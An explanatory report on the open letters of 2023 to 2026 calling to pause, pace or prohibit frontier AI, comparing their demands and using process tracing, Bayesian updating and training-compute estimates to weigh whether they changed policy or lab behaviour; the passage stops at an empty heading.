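# What calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI changed in policy, 2023 to 2026

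## The calls and what each one asked for

Since March 2023, scientists, public figures, employees of AI companies and civil-society groups have published open letters and statements asking companies or governments to pause, slow or prohibit the most advanced AI. The first call came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It drew worldwide press coverage and tens of thousands of signatures, but no company complied. Since then, governments have written AI laws and met at summits, and further calls have appeared. The calls' influence on the laws is hard to establish, partly because their organisers wanted different things.

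All the calls concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In March 2023 that meant GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. By then the companies were competing openly. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that "a race starts today". Google had set up a fast-track review to ship its AI products sooner. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of people who signed the Institute's letter, reports that nearly all of them objected to this rush.

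### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked "all AI labs" to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The Institute also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and added, "That point is now."

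The letter contains no inspection scheme and no penalty. It also does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", which journalists noticed at once. The Institute's staff responded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could, for example, cover runs above some threshold. The compute threshold was therefore an example in the FAQs, not part of the letter that people signed. The staff also narrowed the pause's scope to a very small pool of developers, excluding ordinary AI research and products already on the market.

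Much of the letter describes work to be done alongside the pause. It called for labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Any assessment of the letter's influence on later rules has to consider these proposals as well as the pause. But the ideas were not the Institute's alone, and by its own account it had already been supporting the EU's AI Act and the US standards agency's risk framework, so an audit clause in a later law is weak evidence of the letter's influence.

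Sources disagree on the number of signatures. Struckman and Kupiec, writing within two months of the letter's publication, reported more than 50,000, but the Future of Life Institute's page showed 31,810 names in August 2026. The list is still open, so the count should not have fallen. Pranksters added false names in the first days, and a later removal of unverified entries would explain the drop, but this is a guess. The Institute's lower figure is safer to use.

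The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public only around 28 March. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, says he signed that same day. Since the Future of Life Institute had consulted him on the drafting, 29 March seems to be when his support was publicized, not when he decided to sign. The Future of Life Institute's staff explain the timing by saying that someone shared the letter on social media before an embargo had lifted.

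The six-day gap between the letter's printed date and its publicity can distort a before-and-after comparison. An opinion poll from 25 March belongs to the period before the letter, even though the printed date is earlier. GPT-4 was released only two weeks before the publicity, so a rise in public interest that begins in mid-March has another obvious cause. Before and after are even harder to separate for specialists, because the Institute had been privately collecting signatures from hundreds of researchers for weeks.

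Most signatories seem not to have expected a pause, though only one group of them was asked. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

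They did want attention, but from different audiences. Some hoped to give developers an excuse for caution; Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies". Others wanted to reach the public. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach officials, saying, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."

This is a small study, written for a university course, and its sample leans towards early signers and people connected to MIT. The interviews took place in the spring of 2023, when the labs had already shown no sign of stopping, so signatories could easily say in hindsight that they had never believed in the pause. Still, their answers are specific and often unflattering to themselves, which makes them more credible. If the answers are roughly right, the labs' refusal shows that the letter's literal demand failed, but it is little evidence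 of whether the signatories got what they wanted.

### The extinction warning of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders from Meta had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of release.

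The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence with no addressee, no deadline and no specific action to take or stop. Its stated purpose was to "open up discussion" and to let experts who worried about the gravest risks see how many others shared their concern.

The heads of three leading companies could sign the extinction warning without promising to stop anything. In response to the 2023 pause letter, Anthropic had said only that it was helpful for people to begin debating approaches to safety, Fortune reported. People nevertheless often credit the warning's effects to "pause calls". The two texts are easy to confuse because they appeared ten weeks apart and Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, backed both. The organisers have not always distinguished them either. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety described a new call for a prohibition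 as building on earlier open letters, including its own extinction warning.

When an official quotes the extinction sentence, that is evidence of the warning's reach. Counting it as evidence of the pause letter's reach too would require showing that the letter led to the warning, or that the official was responding to both. Either is possible, but the order of events alone doesn't establish it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

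The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, dropped the six-month limit and changed the target. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is "strong public buy-in". The text contains little else, and does not specify who should impose the prohibition, who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how to measure buy-in.

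Superintelligence broadly means AI that exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as "vastly more capable than humans", which is a stricter definition. A company could build AI that meets the Institute's definition well before it builds AI that meets Bloomberg's.

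The signatories disagreed about what to call their demand. Russell said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said in the same release that experts "want to ban it". The Decoder, a technology news site, described the statement as the return of "the AI pause group". On a plain reading, the statement calls for a conditional prohibition on a future kind of system. It would let a lab train a model better than today's, which the 2023 letter would have stopped, as long as the model fell short of superintelligence.

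Bloomberg's report confirms that the statement came out on 22 October 2025, although one page of the Future of Life Institute's website lists it under 22 September 2025 and the press release is now dated March 2026. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names at launch. The Institute claimed over 15,000 by that evening, and its site showed 134,015 in August 2026. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

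The previous month, more than 200 prominent figures had backed a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN. According to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, they wanted governments to agree on binding international safeguards by 2026, which is not a request for a pause.

### Pacing and moratorium in 2026

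On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version carried 1,171 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, a comparison of that year's open letters, Pielemeier (2026) counted 1,386 names by 10 November and noted that two nonprofits had given organisational support.

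The signatories worried that AI might soon automate AI research, so that each generation of models would build the next faster than people could understand or control. Society might then need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the signatories wrote that the world lacks the means to do it together. They therefore asked the US government, and no one else, to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

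The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. Washington could meet much of this request by funding research into ways to verify what rival labs are training, without delaying any models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". That is too sweeping, since Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment added to the statement that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". However, the text that everyone signed was narrower than his comment.

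The word "pacing" originally had a narrow sense but soon came to mean deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. In mid-September, Amodei urged companies to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) explained the phrase as coordinating a slowdown. Ten days after Amodei spoke, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). A government document that uses the word may therefore have taken it from the employees, the chief executives or Guterres, and may mean either the tools or the slowdown.

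The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026, when a group of civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium, starting at once, under which nobody could develop, deploy or sell frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre put their number at more than 60 in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom organisation that signed, printed the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories define frontier AI by its potential for "severe or widespread harm to humans", so a model could meet the definition even if it were no longer among the most capable.

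They address three parties. Governments are to impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding international agreement. Companies are to cease at once, and investors are to pause financing and press the firms they own to stop. The moratorium would end only when five conditions hold:

- independent certification of models before release, with working means of containment and shutdown
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
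- human rights and environmental checks on companies, with civil and criminal liability for executives too
- a prohibition on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway self-improvement
- strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance

Where the 2023 letter left existing products alone, this call would take some of them off the market.

Two other demands from the same autumn show how much the language had changed. The Future of Life Institute no longer made a timed pause its main demand. Aguirre, its chief executive, asked every country to adopt licensing and liability rules, bar unsafe companies from the market and halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all self-improvement. Popular video creators fronted Team Human's petition, *#TeamHuman*, which called for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which had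 not asked for a slowdown in its one-sentence statement of May 2023, planned to deliver the petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

### The demands side by side

| Text | Addressee | Demand | Duration | Enforcement | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (dated 22 March 2023, public about 28 March) | All AI labs; governments as fallback | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | "Verifiable", method unstated; government moratorium if labs fail to act | 31,810 (August 2026) |
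| Extinction warning (30 May 2023), not a call | None | None; extinction risk as a global priority | None | None | Over 350 at release |
| Statement on Superintelligence (22 October 2025) | None named | Prohibit development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | None stated | Over 700 at launch; 134,015 (August 2026) |
| Pacing the Frontier (28 July 2026) | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing | None | None; the tools are the demand | 1,171 in early version; 1,386 (10 November 2026) |
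| Civil-society call (29 September 2026) | Governments, companies, investors | Moratorium on development, deployment and sale of frontier AI | Until five conditions hold | Government moratorium, then a binding agreement | More than 60 organisations and experts |

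## How to test whether a call changed policy

As soon as the 2023 letter's six months ran out, its organisers implicitly claimed credit for changes in policy. The Future of Life Institute's press statement of 21 September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), says that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The next paragraph begins "Since then" and lists four developments: the EU strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House convened emergency meetings, and polls showed that Americans preferred a slowdown. The Institute did not write that the letter caused any of these, but most readers would infer that it did.

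The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, came closer to saying so. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) asked him what the letter had done. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause but had wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. He then listed results, including "You started getting hearings in the Senate." In *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, a newsletter from about the same time, the institute's staff wrote that, "As encouraged by FLI", Britain had invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Some journalists agreed that the letter had mattered. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears", after which voters voiced concern, technology executives made safety commitments at the White House, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to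 finish their rules.

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling", claiming that only they truly cared about humanity, and added, "It hurts the cause." He believed that despite the attention the letter had won, they had lost their credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need.

Hoffman and the Institute could both be right, because the Institute was talking about the public and governments, while Hoffman was talking about the people who build AI.

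### Five outcomes

A call can have an effect in at least five places, and each needs its own evidence.

| Outcome | What would show a change | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company behaviour | A lab delays, shrinks or stops a training run or a release | Whether the change outlasts a rival's next release |
| Public attention | More news coverage or searches; different answers to the same poll question | Whether any official cares |
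| Official agenda | Hearings, summits, speeches and consultations on the subject | Whether anyone drafts a rule |
| Wording of a rule | New or altered text in a bill, draft or guideline | Whether the text survives to adoption |
| Binding rule in force | A legal duty that applies now and that someone can enforce | Whether companies comply |

Under this scheme, the polls on the Institute's September 2023 list concern public attention, the hearings and White House meetings concern the official agenda, and the EU draft concerns the wording of a rule. The list includes no change in company behaviour and no binding rule in force. The Institute conceded in its newsletter that "a pause never materialized", and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, wrote in the same press statement that "No new laws have passed."

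Attention sometimes leads to hearings, hearings to drafts and drafts to law, as the table might suggest, but any step can fail. Senators can hold a hearing and come away persuaded that regulation is a bad idea. Staff at a standards agency can also write a consequential rule that no newspaper mentions, and a company can change its plans without any rule. So a hearing about AI risk is weak evidence that a law will follow, and a law is weak evidence that public pressure produced it.

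Sociologists make similar distinctions. *Advocacy organizations in the U.S. political process*, a review article in the Annual Review of Sociology, separates setting the agenda, gaining access to decision-makers, winning favourable policies, shaping how officials carry them out, and shifting the long-term priorities of political institutions. These categories leave out company behaviour, which the 2023 letter tried to change first, but they include implementation, which matters because a rule can be in force and still do little.

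Some of the public attention that followed the letter is easy to attribute to it. Struckman and Kupiec describe the public reaction as "explosive", with commentators arguing over the letter's demand, the organisation behind it and even the identities of its signatories. But this shows only that the letter drew attention to itself. It is harder to tell whether the letter also raised total attention to AI risk, because newspapers were already writing widely about ChatGPT.

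### Where attribution goes wrong

The most common error is to treat what came after a call as its result. In *The Pause Letter*, written on the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre (2024), then the Institute's executive director, described a typical sequence. A "flurry of regulatory activity" had followed over the previous twelve months, made up of President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley and the EU's AI Act. Aguirre did not explicitly credit the letter with these measures, and he wrote that it "represented the widespread and rapidly growing concern" about AI. If concern was already widespread and growing, it could have produced the regulation as well as the letter.

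The letter and the policies may have had a common cause. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and then GPT-4 alarmed many people, including some who wrote or signed letters and others who sat in parliaments and ministries. The letter and the policies would then have appeared close together even if no official had read the letter. Tegmark's own account fits this explanation well. He told Albergotti that progress had outrun expectations, that GPT-4 had arrived decades ahead of most forecasts, and that the letter released "pent up anxiety". He may be right that people needed permission to speak, but a senator with the same anxiety could have called a hearing after trying the chatbot, even without the letter.

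Some policies were also under way before the calls were signed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, about two years before the letter. *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (Hurst, 2023) quotes Mark Brakel, the Institute's director of policy, as saying that the Institute had argued since that first proposal that the law must cover GPT-type systems, which at the time meant GPT-3. Any influence the Institute had on the law may therefore have come from ordinary lobbying rather than the letter, a distinction its press office has little reason to make.

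When calls come close together, their effects on policy are difficult to separate. The Institute's anniversary newsletter pointed to a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, referred to a possible risk of extinction from AI. The speech followed both the March letter and the May warning, and "extinction" was the key word of the May warning. Separating the effects is even harder for autumn 2026, when company employees, chief executives, the UN Secretary-General and a coalition of civil-society groups all made appeals within about two months.

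Finally, nearly everyone who could testify has something to gain. An advocacy group attracts donors and members by appearing influential. A politician may like to be seen listening to famous scientists, while a civil servant may prefer to say that the department reached its view independently. Hoffman's company was competing in the race that the letter was meant to interrupt, which is a reason to give his verdict less weight, but not to ignore it. His claim is an informed guess about his peers, but it could be tested by looking for developers who, before March 2023, were willing to work with the people who wrote the letter, and who later refused and gave the letter as their reason.

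Documents that mention a call by name are better evidence than recollections. Hurst reports that the letter was cited in a US Senate hearing and prompted a formal reply from the European Parliament. Anyone can look up the hearing record and the reply, and if they exist, the letter reached both institutions. But parliaments reply to a lot of correspondence, and neither document would show that anyone changed a rule.

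### Process tracing

Political scientists can study such cases with process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines this as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. The method works within a single case, which matters here because there is only one AI Act and we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without the letter.

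The investigator first states the claim precisely enough for evidence to count against it. In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, Befani (2020) discusses almost exactly this problem of establishing that one organisation influenced another's policy. She warns that "X influenced Y" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies the document, how officials used it, and the section of the policy that resulted. For the 2023 letter, "the letter shaped AI regulation" would have to become something like "officials added this reporting duty to this draft because they had read the letter". The investigator then states rival explanations just as precisely, such as the influence of a different organisation's paper with similar content.

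Collier distinguishes four tests for evidence by how passing or failing each one affects the claim. He illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer is killed.

A **straw-in-the-wind** test makes a claim slightly more plausible if the claim passes and slightly less if it fails. In the story, the dog at the stable did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the visitor but does not identify him. A meeting between the letter's organisers and a minister shortly before a policy announcement is similarly weak evidence, because ministers meet many people.

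A claim has to pass a **hoop test** to stay under consideration, but passing does not confirm it. Sherlock Holmes rules out one suspect because only a member of the trainer's household could have put opium in the stable boy's supper. Similarly, the claim that the 2023 letter supplied a clause fails if the clause already appears in a 2022 draft. If it doesn't, the clause could still have come from many other sources.

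Passing a **smoking-gun** test strongly supports the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only somewhat. The opium is an example here too, since it ties the start of the plot to the household. For a call, passing would mean finding an internal memo that tells drafters to add a clause because of the letter, or a distinctive phrase from the letter in the text of a rule. Officials often leave no such memo, so not finding one is weak evidence against the claim.

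Passing a **doubly decisive** test confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals, while failing it eliminates the claim. Single pieces of evidence this strong are rare in social science, as Collier notes, but several weaker ones can be just as decisive together. Holmes rules out two suspects with hoop tests, then uses several weaker clues to conclude that the horse was the killer. A policy researcher might combine minutes in which a ministry rejects a measure, later minutes in which it reverses itself and cites the call, and proof that nothing else relevant happened in between.

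Collier cautions against applying the categories rigidly. In his Sherlock Holmes example, how much the surgical knife found on the dead trainer proves depends on how unusual one thinks the knife is. Similarly, the weight of matching language depends on how distinctive it is. A law that applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would be stronger evidence of the 2023 letter's influence than an audit clause, which would match many other proposals.

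In a 2019 addendum, he adds that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. ChatGPT may have made officials want to act, and they may have got the idea of what to do from a letter. The useful question is therefore whether the policy would have come about with ChatGPT but without the letter, rather than which of the two caused it.

Befani gives rough, illustrative probabilities for three kinds of evidence. For each, she estimates how likely an investigator would be to find the evidence if the influence were real, and how likely if it were not. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. The last two columns below follow from her estimates.

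| Evidence | Chance of finding it if influence is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement between the two documents (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Large amounts of matching text (smoking gun) | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Confidential drafts shared in advance (straw-in-the-wind) | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 0.35 |

Advocates usually point to broad agreement, but on these numbers it is the weakest evidence of the three when present, because half of all policies the call did not influence would show it too. It is informative only when it is missing.

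Befani is also wary of testimony from friendly insiders. Suppose someone at an institution says that an outside organisation influenced it, and that person is on good terms with the organisation. An evaluator who hopes to find influence will be inclined to treat the statement as a smoking gun, without asking what else might have led the person to make it. The evaluator could also fail to look into the institution's contacts with other groups, or forget that another group had published something similar. All of these mistakes make the evidence appear stronger than it is.

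### Where to start: the prior

Before weighing evidence about whether a call changed a particular policy, one needs a starting estimate of how likely that is, called a prior. Research on lobbying suggests setting it low.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues examined 98 issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* and found that 60% of recent lobbying campaigns in Washington had failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns, and the system strongly favoured the status quo. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a review of articles from 68 political science and sociology journals, reports that most often neither opinion nor advocacy influenced policy. Burstein's *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020) observes that researchers usually expect to find an effect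 and are disappointed more often than not.

These findings apply only loosely to open letters. A letter is a single publication, whereas a lobbying campaign can last for years and employ people who know which subcommittee to contact. But the 2023 letter was far more famous than most campaigns, and many governments were still forming their views on frontier AI that spring, which may have made them easier for outsiders to influence.

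A campaign may get the policy it wanted even though the government would have adopted that policy anyway. A 60% failure rate therefore doesn't imply a 40% prior that a call was necessary, meaning that the policy would not have come about without it. About 10% seems a reasonable starting point for that claim. The prior should be far higher for a weaker claim, such as that some officials discussed the letter.

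### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government requires developers to report their largest training runs, and someone claims that an open letter was necessary for the rule. The prior probability that the claim is true is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

Bayes' rule says how to revise the odds when evidence arrives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The first piece of evidence is a former official's statement in an interview that the ministry would never have acted without the letter. If the claim is true, there is perhaps a 60% chance that the official would make it. If it is false, there might still be a 30% chance, since the official knows the letter's organisers and people tend to turn their memories into better stories. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, which doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

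Next, a researcher finds a draft of the same rule dated four months before the letter. If the letter was necessary, the chance of finding such a draft is low, say 5%, but not zero, because ministers might have shelved the rule until the letter gave them a reason to bring it back. If the letter was not necessary, the chance is higher, say 50%. The likelihood ratio is 5/50, or 0.1, so the odds that the letter was necessary fall to 2 to 90.

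| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 10% | 50% |
| After the official's testimony | 2 | 18% | 67% |
| After the earlier draft | 0.1 | 2% | 17% |

Even someone who began at even odds should end up doubting the claim. The draft outweighs the more vivid testimony because it would be much less likely if the claim were true than if it were false. If the researcher had searched a complete archive and found no earlier draft, the ratio would be 95/50, or 1.9. Together with the testimony, that would have raised the 10% prior to about 30%, still leaving the claim more likely false than true.

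Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, and often they aren't. Five officials from the same office who tell the same story may have picked it up from one another, and counting them as five witnesses would multiply the odds by 32 on what is close to a single piece of evidence.

Critics can object that the inputs are made up. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, accept that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they value explicit numbers partly because they show where two people disagree. Suppose a critic thinks that ministers had already abandoned the early draft, and that finding an abandoned draft would be fairly likely, say 25%, even if the letter was necessary. The draft's ratio becomes 0.5, which exactly cancels the testimony and returns the estimate to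 10%. The disagreement is then about whether ministers had abandoned the draft before the letter appeared, which archival records might show.

Even with a posterior of 2%, the letter might have brought the rule forward by six months or added a clause to it. Each of those is a separate claim that needs its own prior and evidence. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development, says that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention.

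### Polls and news counts

Public attention is easier to measure, because pollsters and news archives produce numbers at regular intervals. The usual tool is an interrupted time series. The researcher takes many measurements before an event, fits a trend to them, and extends the trend past the event as an estimate of what would have happened without it. The effect is the gap between that projection and what people actually said or published. In its simplest form the model is

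$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t + e_t$

where $Y_t$ is the measurement at time $t$, $T$ is the time of the event, and $D_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The starting level is $a$ and the old trend is $b$. A sudden jump shows up in $c$ and a change in the trend in $d$, while $e_t$ is whatever the model fails to explain.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that newspapers ran 200 articles on AI risk in the week before a call, and that the number had been growing by 10 a week. The projection for the next week is 210, so if the papers ran 400, the estimated jump is 190. Some of those articles will be reports about the call itself, so a spike that fades after a fortnight means only that the call was news. A lasting rise would be better evidence of a wider effect.

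The calculation depends on nothing else having happened at about the same time, but GPT-4 was released in March 2023, shortly before the letter became public. A weekly series has only about two points between the two events, too few to work out where GPT-4 alone would have taken the trend. A monthly poll may have none. A poll question about pausing AI can also hardly have a long record from before anyone prominent had proposed a pause. Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter" and mentioned a recent one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A single reading from September can't show whether opinion had changed since March, or why.

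A control group of people who had heard about GPT-4 but not about the letter would help separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's. Newspapers in a country whose press largely ignored the letter might work as a control, but they probably paid less attention to GPT-4 too. Without a control, a single jump after the letter is compatible with the letter having had a large effect, a small one or none.

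If attention jumped after each of several calls and rarely in other weeks, coincidence would be a poor explanation. But organisers choose when to publish, and they have good reason to publish when AI is already in the news, so attention may already be rising before a call appears.

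## AI companies kept training, March 2023 to July 2026

No AI company announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter, so none complied, because the letter demanded a public pause. It is harder to establish that every lab kept training through the six months, from late March to late September 2023, because companies announce their models but seldom their training runs. The organisers saw no sign of a slowdown. Max Tegmark told Albergotti that September that the pace of the technology had been "about as expected."

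### Releases and training runs

Three of the largest developers released new models during the six months: Google's PaLM 2 on 10 May, Anthropic's Claude 2 on 11 July and Meta's Llama 2 on 18 July. None of them exceeded the letter's limit, the power of GPT-4, when measured by total training computation, as the Future of Life Institute's staff had suggested. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. It estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The three new models are not on the list, so each probably took less than half of GPT-4's computation.

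But a release date is weak evidence of what a lab was training at the time. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips. The Information reported that OpenAI had completed the model before ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. So at least six months passed between the start of training and the release. A lab that began training a larger model on the day the letter became public, and worked at the same speed, would have released it in October 2023 at the earliest, after the letter's proposed six-month pause would have ended.

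The best evidence of training during the six months therefore comes from models that appeared afterwards. When Google launched PaLM 2 in May, it said its next model, Gemini, was still in training. In December it announced the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4. The version in training in May could have been a smaller one, but Google probably could not have announced Ultra in December if it had stopped training for six months.

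Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, on 12 July 2023, during the proposed pause. By early 2025 xAI had trained Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | Probably under 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Under 0.5 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | Probably under 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Under 0.5 |
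| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | Probably under 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Under 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.8 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 22 |
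| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 24 |

On Epoch AI's full list, 14 models have a higher estimate than GPT-4, one has the same estimate and nine have a lower one. Another eight, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. Some of those eight probably belong above GPT-4 too, so 14 is more likely too low than too high.

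The count is only as good as the estimates. Where a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, the arithmetic is simple: training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. For GPT-4 Epoch AI had to work from the hardware:

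computation = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of the peak achieved

Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and achieves about a third of that in practice. At that rate, 25,000 of them running for 95 days perform 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

For many other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, Epoch AI had neither kind of figure and inferred the computation from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose true computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo's tiny lead over GPT-4 is well within that error. A stricter count, limited to models estimated at more than 2.2 times GPT-4's computation, leaves six models from five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's entry, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. All five companies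 later went well past the letter's limit, whatever they did in the summer of 2023.

Judging the companies by training computation also favors them, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount. Claude 3 Opus was probably trained with less computation than GPT-4, but it scored higher on most of the benchmarks that Anthropic published. It therefore fits the letter's description of systems "more powerful than GPT-4".

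Growth in training computation may have slowed after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, would have used about 40 times as much computation, but it used 24 times as much. These figures are uncertain enough that the gap may not be real. If it is, money and disappointing results explain it better than the letter does. Transformer reports that by late 2024 companies were seeing too little return from ever larger training runs. Developers have also become more secretive, so they may well have done larger runs than Grok 4's that outsiders can't measure.

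### Altman's remark about GPT-5

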